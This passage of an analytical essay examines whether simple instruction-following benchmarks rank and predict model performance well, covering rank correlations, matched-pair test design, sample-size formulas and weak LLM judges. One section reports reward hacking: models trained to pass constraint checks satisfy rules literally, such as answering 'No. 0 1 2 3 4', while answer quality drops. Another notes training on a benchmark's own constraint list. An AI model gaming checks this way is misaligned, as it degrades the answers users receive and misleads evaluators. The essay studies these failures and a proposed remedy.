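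The industrial part of CCR-Bench is even narrower, since all 40 items are medical. Xue and colleagues name healthcare, finance and autonomous systems as fields where a misread instruction can have serious consequences. The workflow tasks add customer service, real estate and a few other settings, with five to ten items each. A bank could learn from CCR-Bench that a model sometimes adds unwanted text to a medical note, but it couldn't learn how often the model would misapply the bank's own rules.

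The critique is right that IFEval doesn't represent real use, but the benchmarks meant to replace it haven't solved the problem. WildIFEval and SEQUOR take their constraints from the same log of chats from April to August 2023, and some of CCR-Bench's public requests come from it too. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 900 million people now use ChatGPT every week. Their requests may differ greatly from those of people trying out chatbots in 2023, and outside researchers would need recent usage logs from AI companies to find out.

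## Whether scores on simple tests mislead

The critique concludes that because the tests are simple, their scores mislead. Whether that follows depends on how people use the scores. A buyer may use them to rank models, a company may use one to predict how often a model will succeed with its customers, and a developer may train a model to raise its score. If a test gave every model half its true success rate, it would rank the models correctly, but anyone who read the scores as success rates would underestimate every model by half.

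### Ranking models

Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on both IFBench and ComplexIF's verifiable split, with thinking off. The table gives strict prompt-level pass rates in percent.

| Model | IFBench | ComplexIF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 43.3 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 37.0 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 34.7 | 15.8 |
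| Qwen3.5 4B | 28.3 | 14.8 |

The ComplexIF scores are only 46% to 67% of the IFBench scores, but the order is similar. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar. It is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, 0 when the orders are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.82$$

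Seven models are too few to pin this number down. The usual approximate 95% interval,

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.82) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{7-3}}\right),$$

runs from 0.18 to 0.97. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the agreement, since only 86 of the 5,040 possible orders (1.7%) would match this well or better. But the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. One small gap also has a large effect on the result. Qwen3.5 27B passed just two more of IFBench's 300 prompts than Qwen3.6 27B, and if the two had swapped places, the correlation would be 0.93.

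A bigger problem is that ComplexIF's verifiable split takes its constraints from IFBench, covering 54 of IFBench's 58 types. The agreement between the two benchmarks therefore shows only that models rank similarly when the same kinds of constraint appear in a conversation. It can't show that a test of separate constraints ranks models correctly for structured work.

ComplexIF's rubric split is a more independent comparison because it tests requirements such as tone and audience. Its ranking of all 14 models correlates at 0.92 with the ranking on the verifiable split, but the leader changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 points on the verifiable split and loses to it by almost 4 on the rubric split. However, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rubric tasks and was one of the three judges, and its lead is only 1.6 points in the scores from GPT-5.5, another judge.

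### Rankings on simple and structured tests

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) test the critique more directly in *When Thinking Fails*. They ran the same models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, which includes sequences, conditions and nesting. The table shows scores for eleven of the models, all from early 2025 or before. Both scores are calculated per constraint, and the ComplexBench score includes that benchmark's penalty for failed prerequisites.

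| Model | IFEval (%) | Rank | ComplexBench (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 1 | 69.8 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 2 | 66.9 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 3 | 67.5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 4 | 66.8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 5 | 71.2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 6 | 55.8 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.4 | 7 | 50.0 | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 8 | 60.4 | 6 |
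| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 9 | 36.0 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.9 | 10 | 44.1 | 9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 16.8 | 11 | 18.9 | 11 |

The rank correlation between IFEval and ComplexBench is 0.86, so IFEval does separate strong models from weak ones. But it doesn't help rank the top five, where the correlation is -0.1 and DeepSeek-V3 moves from fifth on IFEval to first on ComplexBench. Mixtral scores 22 points below Llama 3 8B on IFEval but almost 5 points above it on ComplexBench, so IFEval would also have misled anyone choosing between those two models.

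This pattern is typical of a test that has become too easy for the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that such a benchmark can still work as a coarse filter but is less reliable for ranking the top models. It cites an analysis by Akhtar and colleagues that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. On IFEval's 541 prompts, a score of 93% has a margin of error of about 2 points. In Alibaba's comparison of five flagship models, the gap between each score and the next is smaller than that.

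Adding more constraints of the same kind hardly changes how models rank. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, wrote 30 types of checkable constraint for Python code, most taken from the rules of a linter, a program that checks code for style and common mistakes. One limits line length, for example, and another limits the number of branches in a function. They added as many as five constraints to each of 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, then tested 31 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

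On the practical tasks, Claude 4 Opus came first with one constraint (88.8%) and with five (46.8%). Across all 31 models, the one-constraint and five-constraint rankings have a correlation of 0.98. The correlation is high partly because both rankings use the same tasks and the lists of five presumably include the single constraint. Still, a buyer who only wanted to know how the models ranked would have learned little from the other four constraints.

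### Instructions that go against a model's habits

*Inverse IFEval* changes the ranking much more, without complex structure. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, require kinds of responses that are rare in training. A model may have to give advice without bullet points or paragraph breaks, write code without comments, or answer a question incorrectly on purpose. LLM judges check the answers, and they agreed with human experts in 98% of test cases.

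The paper charts the ranks of 13 model versions on both benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come first and second on each. Doubao-Seed-1.6 rises from 12th on IFEval to 6th on the other benchmark, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct falls from joint 5th to last. The correlation between the two sets of charted ranks is 0.47.

Much of the disagreement involves models that answer without reasoning first. All three in the chart rank lower on Inverse IFEval than on IFEval. Among the other ten models, the correlation is 0.71. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning, which can let a model detect that it is about to fall back on its usual format and correct itself.

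A ban on bullet points is as simple as anything in IFEval, so a lack of structure can't explain these changes in rank. IFEval also leaves out unfamiliar instructions, which a benchmark could still miss even if it added chains and nested conditions. It is less clear how much this matters to users, since the paper doesn't claim that its instructions are useful in practice. A low score also may not indicate a lack of ability. GPT-OSS 120B gave a deliberately wrong answer on only 33% of the English questions that asked for one, perhaps because its training discouraged false statements.

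The table summarises the rank correlations, with approximate 95% intervals. None of the comparisons includes a flagship model of late 2026.

| Rankings compared | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-IF with one constraint and with five | 31 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| ComplexIF's verifiable and rubric splits | 14 | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| IFEval and ComplexBench | 11 | 0.86 | 0.55 to 0.96 |
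| IFBench and ComplexIF's verifiable split | 7 | 0.82 | 0.18 to 0.97 |
| IFEval and Inverse IFEval | 13 | 0.47 | -0.11 to 0.81 |

These samples mix weak and strong models, which raises the correlations. A buyer choosing among a few leading models should expect less agreement.

### Predicting how often a model succeeds

Simple tests are much worse at predicting success rates. GPT-4.1 fully satisfies 87.8% of the prompts in IFEval, 62.9% in AdvancedIF, and 11.9% in the content-and-format part of CCR-Bench. Each number describes only one mix of requests, so none of them is the model's general rate of following instructions.

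IFBench shows how far a score can fall even when the test format stays the same. Pyatkin and colleagues took 300 real user requests that had been held out of the public release of WildChat, a log of real conversations. They added one or two constraints to each, drawn from 58 new types that a program can check. Some types came from users' suggestions, and others test basic skills such as counting and copying. One requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%, and by 2026 Gemma 4 31B reached only 51% with thinking turned off.

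Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models strongly overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types. According to the report on Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia generated training data from IFEval's list of constraints, which is direct evidence that at least one developer trained a model for the test. But the low IFBench scores alone don't prove overfitting. The new constraints were meant to be challenging, so a model with no special preparation for IFEval could also do worse on them.

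The training experiments are better evidence. In one, a model was trained on the same types of constraint as IFEval but with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test's own range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well as that second model or better. So a model can learn a constraint mainly for the values it was trained on.

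Other results show that practice does transfer to new constraints. After training on IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, whose constraint types were not in its training data. What the model learned therefore applied beyond IFEval's list, though it still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts.

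### The same request in ten versions

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, made much smaller changes to the prompts. To build IFEval++, they had a language model write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, and a checker based on another model filtered out faulty ones. Three variants rephrase the request. Three add a requirement that doesn't conflict with the original one or count towards the score. The last three change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

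Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of prompts for which a model passes all ten versions. If $s_{ij}$ is 1 when the model passes version $j$ of prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{reliable@10} = \frac{1}{541}\sum_{i=1}^{541} s_{i1} \times s_{i2} \times \dots \times s_{i,10}$$

GPT-5 was the best of the 46 models, with 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on all ten versions. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model, went from 92.1% to 71.0%. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%.

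Most of these drops come from requiring a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt, rather than from the rewording itself. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, less than the actual 78.4%. GPT-5 passed both the original and a single rephrased version for 93.3% of the prompts, so when it passed the original, it also passed the rephrased version about 97% of the time. There must also be prompts where it failed the original but passed a variant, and reliable@10 counts those as failures. A model's average over many wordings could therefore be close to its IFEval score.

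Adding a requirement to a prompt lowered scores more than rewording it did. GPT-5 passed both the original and all three reworded versions for 90.4% of the prompts, but passed both the original and all three versions with an added requirement for 86.5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 88.9% and 80.0%. The checker tested only the original requirements, so the larger drop fits the evidence that constraints interfere with one another.

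The difference between the two measures matters most for companies. The IFEval score is roughly accurate for someone who sends one request and can try again. A company whose customers phrase the same request in a hundred ways may care more about whether the model handles every phrasing, which a score of 96% doesn't measure.

The ranking again changes fairly little. Among the 26 open models, the rankings on the original prompts and under reliable@10 correlate at about 0.88. Gemma 3 27B moved the furthest, from 17th to 7th, but only about six points separate those two places under reliable@10.

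### Do checkable constraints reflect what people prefer?

If simple constraints were irrelevant to real use, scores on them should have little to do with which models people like. Zhong and colleagues compared their results with ratings from LMArena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Its ratings for coding rest on more than 800,000 votes. For each model they combined the share of single constraints met (IF) with the share of programs that passed their tests (Func):

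$$\alpha \times \text{IF} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{Func}$$

They then looked for the weight $\alpha$ that best matched the ratings. For practical tasks, the best weight on constraints was 0.4 when they compared scores and 0.7 when they compared ranks. Constraints alone predicted the ranking of models better than working code did, with a correlation more than 0.1 higher, but working code was the better predictor for contest problems.

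The constraint score came from prompts with just one constraint each, so even the simplest version of the test was informative. This is some of the best evidence for simple tests, but it has two weaknesses. First, Zhong and colleagues chose the weight for mixing the two scores after seeing the ratings, and the best mixture can never do worse than either score alone, because weights of 0 and 1 are among the options. Second, the programming tests barely separate the leading models. Seven of them solved between 46.5% and 52.3% of the practical tasks, with GPT-5 at the bottom, so almost any other sensible measure could have ranked them better.

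Finally, the voters didn't set these constraints. A person who asks for a script to rename files probably has no view on the number of branches per function. Recent, carefully trained models may do well both at following style rules and at pleasing voters. If so, the correlation helps predict which models people will like, but raising a model's constraint score wouldn't necessarily make people like it more.

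### What happens when developers train on the score

The version of Tülu 3 that Pyatkin and colleagues trained gained 19 points on IFBench but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an LLM judge compares the general quality of answers. Its mathematics and general knowledge scores fell by only one to two points. The researchers give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Most models write a usable recipe but break the rule, while models trained on checkable constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

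Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained small models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five set-ups, with a reward for passing constraint checks. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts whose constraints the model had already met before training, so meeting more constraints doesn't fully explain the loss.

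Similar failures occur in much larger models. Asked a question with no constraints, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an answer that three judges rated 9.3 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but was rated 2.0. Yoon and colleagues also found that frontier models with higher IFBench scores tend to write worse answers. Some trade-off between the two scores is to be expected even without training on the test, because a model that ignores a difficult constraint is free to write a good answer.

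The table shows how this training affected scores on richer tests, which is the most important result for the critique. It gives the scores in percent, before and after training, for three of the five set-ups.

| Model | AdvancedIF, single requests | ComplexBench, constraints on meaning | ComplexBench, constraints on format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | 18.1 → 12.4 | 53.6 → 47.4 | 50.7 → 50.5 |
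| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7 → 28.4 | 60.8 → 56.4 | 51.4 → 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 41.1 → 44.6 | 67.4 → 66.5 | 57.7 → 63.1 |

Training improved only 14 of 45 scores across five set-ups and nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. Format constraints, which most resemble the training data, did best. The thinking models' scores fell less than the others' and sometimes rose. IFBench scores improved greatly in all five set-ups, so a developer who looked only at IFBench would have missed these weaker results.

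Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, keeps the simple constraints and changes the reward. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. They then calculate how likely the model finds each of these answers as a reply to the request alone, averaged over its tokens. Call these values $\ell_0$ for the answer written with the constraints and $\ell_1$ for the one written without. During training, a new answer with likelihood $\ell$ that meets a share $r$ of its constraints earns

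$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus goes to answers that meet constraints and are also plausible replies to the request. It has an upper limit because models assign very high likelihood to repetitive text. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood, answers grew to more than three times their original length and became full of repeated phrases, and their quality fell by half.

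With CALIF, the average IFBench score rose to 34.6%, a smaller gain than with the plain reward, but quality stayed at 4.6 and 40 of the 45 scores on the richer tests improved. The constraints were as simple and fragmented as before. Much of the harm from training on simple tests therefore comes from rewarding a response for meeting constraints without considering how well it does the task, and developers can reduce that harm without writing structured prompts.

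### Does the choice of test change a research finding?

Researchers also use benchmarks to compare methods, and they could choose the wrong one by relying on a simple test. For example, published findings conflict on whether reasoning helps a model follow instructions. When Li and colleagues told models to think step by step before answering, scores fell for all but one model on IFEval and for every model on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval and from 55.8% to 54.9% on ComplexBench.

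Researchers read the affected answers and found that reasoning helped with layout and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when a model focused on planning the content and missed a word limit, or added a helpful explanation despite a rule against extra text.

Later studies found the opposite. On ComplexIF, thinking raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 15 points, and thinking models also did better on Inverse IFEval. The choice of test can't explain this conflict, because results on ComplexBench conflict too. Yoon and colleagues report four ComplexBench scores each for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and thinking raised all of them, by 0.8 to 6.5 points.

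The kind of reasoning is a more likely explanation. Most of Li and colleagues' models were not trained to reason and did so only because a prompt told them to, whereas Qwen3's developers trained it to think before it answers. Li and colleagues found only small differences between models trained to reason and their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and 0.1 points lower on ComplexBench.

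Sampling settings may also affect scores. Li and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next token. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B, with thinking on at this temperature, used up its entire token budget on 73% of ComplexIF's tasks, mostly by repeating itself, compared with 2% at the developer's recommended settings. A researcher who used temperature 0 could have concluded on any benchmark that thinking harms instruction following.

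Another result in *When Thinking Fails* does depend on the test. Li and colleagues tried several ways to undo the harm from step-by-step prompting. In one of them, self-reflection, the model reviews its reasoning and draft answer and then revises them. Compared with step-by-step prompting alone, self-reflection raised the IFEval scores of eight of the eleven models in the earlier table, and the average gain was 2.5 points. On ComplexBench it lowered the scores of eight of the eleven, and the average loss was 1.7 points. The table shows the scores for DeepSeek-V3.

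| Method | IFEval (%) | ComplexBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85.2 | 71.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.3 | 71.1 |
| Reasoning and self-reflection | 88.3 | 65.2 |

A developer deciding whether to use self-reflection with DeepSeek-V3 would have adopted it after testing only on IFEval, but rejected it after testing only on ComplexBench. The results may differ because a model can fix a word count or delete a comma without affecting anything else, whereas revising one step of a structured answer can break the steps that depend on it. ComplexBench's penalty for failed prerequisites would then lower the score further.

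## What a structurally complex test must measure and how to score it

Self-reflection helped DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and hurt it on ComplexBench, but the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, prompt lengths, numbers of constraints and scoring rules as well as in structure. Any of these differences could have caused the reversal. To measure the effect of structure, a test has to change the structure and keep everything else the same.

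The critique involves six features, and a test would have to vary each of them separately.

| Feature | Versions to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of constraints | Three constraints and ten | The task and the types of constraint |
| How constraints are joined | Steps that use each other's results and steps with their own figures | The number and type of steps |
| Nesting depth | Fields at the top level of a JSON object and the same fields inside other fields | The format and the rules for each field |
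| Entanglement | A staff schedule where one absence moves everybody and one where it moves one person | The number of people and rules |
| Turns | All constraints in one message and the same constraints spread over ten | The wording and the final request |
| Setting | An expense claim and a laboratory report | The structure and the checks |

Existing benchmarks often let two of these change together. In IFHierBench, prompts at depth 3 have about five times as many constraints as those at depth 0. ComplexIF always puts the first constraint in the opening message, so that constraint is older in longer conversations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of its age from that of the conversation's length.

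### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two versions of one item with the same constraints, once in structured form and once as a flat list. The same model answers both. If it passes only the flat version in $b$ of $n$ pairs and only the structured version in $c$, then

$$\text{effect of structure} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

A difficult topic makes both versions harder, so its effect largely cancels out in the comparison. Ji and colleagues used this paired design in their study of roles and found the largest losses in rules about keywords, forbidden words, length and fixed closing phrases.

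LIFT-Bench, by Goldstein and colleagues, comes closest to making such a comparison for structure with recent models. Each model writes a document on a topic from Wikipedia. In structured tasks, the model gets an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For example, the history section of a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Flat tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document. The table gives the average score for six of the models, where 1 means that the model met every requirement.

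| Model | Structured tasks | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Eight of the nine main models did worse on the flat tasks than on the structured ones, even though the flat tasks have roughly a tenth as many constraints. A critic of IFEval would expect the opposite. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.5 first on structured tasks and fifth on flat ones.

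However, the flat tasks come from a separate run of the generator, so these are not matched pairs. Nothing checks a task's constraints against one another, so some may conflict. A rule is also harder to follow across a whole document than in one section. Still, the result shows that dividing constraints among sections can make them easier to follow, presumably because the model can deal with a few at a time.

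LIFT-Bench isolates the effect of the number of constraints much better, because its structured tasks come in versions with the same outlines. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints in one section fixed and added more to the others. For each step up in density, the score on the fixed section fell by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Adding constraints elsewhere therefore hardly affected the strongest models.

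### Varying several features at once

A factorial design tests the features in combination, so one experiment can measure each feature's effect and show whether they interact. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used one to study the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The agent was Claude Code, running mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule in the file required it to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", and a program checked each function for it.

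McMillan varied four features of the file. The study tested 23 of the 120 possible combinations, plus a condition with no file, and ran each 50 times. Further runs on a second project and two other models brought the total to 1,650 sessions. The table shows the share of functions with the comment for Sonnet 4.6 on the main project.

| Feature | Levels | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
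| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | Five, from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| A second file that contradicts the rule | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of the four features or three interactions that McMillan tested had a detectable effect. The data suggest that length and contradiction have no effect, but for the other two features they only rule out effects of more than about 6 points. Without a configuration file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so the agent wrote it only because of the rule.

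The coding task made a much bigger difference. The agent followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics page but in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Each task ran equally often under every condition, so this 26-point gap could not distort the comparison between files. If the longest files had been used mostly for the sidebar task, file length would have seemed to matter a great deal. On a second, larger project, the rate was 11 points lower with the same file.

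Compliance also declined within a session. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function, although one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis, so it needs separate confirmation.

The study provides little evidence about the critique itself, because it rearranged a file around one trivial rule, with no conditions, chains or nested outputs. The same design would work for testing those features. With two levels for each of the six features, there are $2^6 = 64$ combinations, and a suitable half of them is enough to estimate every feature's effect and every interaction between two features. The lower level for the number of constraints has to be at least two or three, since a single constraint can't be chained to or entangled with another.

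### An expense claim as a test item

The following request has a currency step, a cap, a condition and a nested output:

> Prepare an expense claim from these receipts: hotel €200, dinner €75, taxi €30. Convert them to pounds at £0.80 to the euro. The company pays at most £50 for a dinner. If the claim then comes to more than £240, a manager has to approve it; otherwise approval is automatic. Return a JSON object with the keys "converted", "dinner_paid", "total" and "approval". Inside "converted", give the amounts for "hotel", "dinner" and "taxi". Inside "approval", give the "route" ("manager" or "automatic") and a "note" of at most 12 words.

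The receipts come to £160, £60 and £24. The company pays £50 of the dinner, so the total is £234 and approval is automatic. A program can make six checks:

1. The answer is a JSON object with the required keys in the right places.
2. The three converted amounts are correct.
3. The amount paid for dinner is £50.
4. The total is £234.
5. The route is "automatic".
6. The note has at most 12 words.

Every check depends on the format, since the program can't find the values without it. The cap depends on the converted dinner bill, the total depends on the conversions and the cap, and the route depends on the total. The note's length depends only on the format. The threshold is deliberately close to the total, so a model that forgets the cap will calculate £244 and send the claim to a manager.

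A flat twin could state all the results and ask the model to put them into JSON, but then it would test copying, and the difference between the versions would include the difficulty of the arithmetic. A better twin keeps the arithmetic and gives each step its own figures:

> Return a JSON object with the keys "hotel", "dinner", "taxi", "dinner_paid", "total", "route" and "note". For "hotel", "dinner" and "taxi", convert €200, €75 and €30 to pounds at £0.80 to the euro. For "dinner_paid", give what a company pays towards a £65 dinner if its limit is £50. For "total", add £150, £45 and £37. For "route", write "automatic". For "note", write at most 12 words.

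The twin also gets six checks, but a mistake in one step can't affect another. If a model passes the twin and fails the original, arithmetic alone is unlikely to be the reason. The pair doesn't show which structural feature caused the failure. To find that out, the test needs intermediate versions, such as one that keeps the chain of calculations but puts all the fields at the top level. It also needs items with other figures, so that a model that always writes "automatic" gets some of them wrong. If the threshold were £230, for example, the right route would be "manager".

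### Scoring three answers to the claim

Suppose three models each make one mistake:

- Answer A is correct except that the note has 15 words.
- Answer B ignores the cap. It pays £60 for dinner, gives a total of £244 and sends the claim to a manager.
- Answer C takes the £50 cap as €50 and pays £40 for dinner. The total is £224, so approval is still automatic.

The dependency score in the table follows ComplexBench's rule, in which a check counts only if everything it depends on has passed.

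| Answer | Checks passed | Average | All-or-nothing | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 83% | 0 | 83% |
| B | 1, 2, 6 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 67% | 0 | 50% |

The average gives C credit for the right route even though C reached it from a wrong total, and the dependency score removes that credit. Mathematics examiners often instead mark each step against the student's own earlier results. All three answers would then score 83%, because B correctly sends a claim of £244 to a manager and C correctly approves one of £224.

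The choice depends on what the score is for. An accountant would reject B and C and might not care about A's long note, so a company could weight the checks differently. A developer who wants to know which skill is missing would do best with the examiners' method, which counts each mistake once.

All-or-nothing scoring is the fairest way to compare the two versions of a pair, because one mistake fails either version. A model that forgets one cap fails three checks in the original but only one in the twin, so the average across checks would show an effect of structure even if the model made the same mistakes in both. A dependency score can make this worse, as in ComplexBench's comparison of chains with flat lists.

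Whichever method they use, designers must decide in advance whether an opening line such as "Here is your claim" makes the whole answer fail, as it may in *IFHierBench*.

### How many pairs a test needs

Only the pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of an effect. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard method for comparing two classifiers on the same items, uses just those. The number of pairs needed therefore depends on how often the outcomes differ. If $d$ is the share of pairs with different outcomes and $\delta$ is the effect to detect, then approximately

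$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{d - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If a model passes only the flat version in 20% of pairs and only the structured version in 10%, then $d = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n \approx 227$. With the same $\delta$, the test needs about 150 pairs if the outcomes differ in 20% of them, and about 306 if they differ in 40%.

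Without pairing, comparing pass rates of 70% and 60% would take about 353 flat items and 353 unrelated structured ones. The content-and-format part of CCR-Bench has 64 requests. With only that many pairs, a test could reliably detect effects of about 18 percentage points or more (again with $d = 0.3$).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that allows for repeated answers. In one of its examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Setting the temperature to 0 does not replace repetition. It removes the randomness from each answer, but Miller shows that it can triple the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

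Similar items contain less information than unrelated ones. If designers make ten expense claims from one template, a model that misreads the template may fail all ten. For $m$ items per template with a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the required number rises by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten items per template and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, which raises the number of pairs from 227 to about 840. The problem is common. In DROP, a reading test, several questions share a passage, and the margin of error tripled when Miller accounted for this.

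Comparing many models also takes more items, because each additional comparison is another chance of a false alarm. Six models make 15 pairs, and a simple correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate among them, which raises the number of items required by about 80%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Claims about their ranking held up only if the analysis both compared the models question by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

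In a factorial test, half the items have each feature and half lack it, so the same few hundred answers can be used to measure the effect of all six features. Harada and colleagues similarly pooled their data. They fitted one curve to the results for all ten constraint counts, so they needed only about 50 tasks per count to get stable predictions for GPT-4o.

### What an unreliable judge does to the result

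A program can grade the expense claim because every value has a fixed place. If the company wanted the note to explain tactfully why it had not paid for the whole dinner, the test would need an LLM judge. Many realistic requirements also need one, so grades on a more realistic test are usually less certain.

Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers that their programs had already checked. The programs passed 57.4% of answers to prompts with five constraints and 21.3% of answers to prompts with more, a drop of 36 points. GPT-4o passed 81.5% and 65.7%, a drop of only 16 points.

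These figures fit a judge with a single weakness. Suppose it accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers and catches a share $t$ of the faulty ones. If the true pass rate is $p$, the judge reports

$$s\,p + (1-t)(1-p)$$

With $s = 1$ and $t = 0.435$, the formula almost exactly reproduces the judge's two results. GPT-4o may have missed a violation in more than half of the faulty answers, regardless of the list's length. In that case, the measured difference between two pass rates is the true difference multiplied by $s + t - 1$, here 0.435. A real effect of 10 points would appear as about 4 points, and a test would need roughly five times as many pairs to detect it.

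A judge that misses more errors in structured answers than in flat ones can make structure appear to help. Suppose a model passes 70% of both versions, and the judge accepts every correct answer but catches 60% of faulty flat answers and only 40% of faulty structured ones. The reported pass rate would be 82% for the flat version and 88% for the structured one.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to expect this. The benchmark, created by a team that includes several of the ComplexBench researchers, tests judges on 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Programs or pairs of human annotators decided whether each answer met each constraint, and another person made spot checks. A judge has to check the constraints and rank several answers to the same instruction. Kendall's correlation measures how well its ranking matches the human one, where 1 means the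 same order and 0 means no relation.

The table gives results for five of the 22 judges and for people who had not worked on the dataset. F1 combines how many cases a judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

| Judge | F1 for constraints met | F1 for violations | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
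| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The judges recognised satisfied constraints almost as well as people did but were worse at finding violations, a weakness that ManyIFEval's figures also suggest. They did worse on chains and conditions than on single constraints or flat lists. They also ranked answers less accurately when instructions had more constraints or the answers came from stronger models. These weaknesses all make it harder to grade the tests that the critique calls for. None of the judges was a flagship model of late 2026, and newer models may do better.

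### Do different judges agree?

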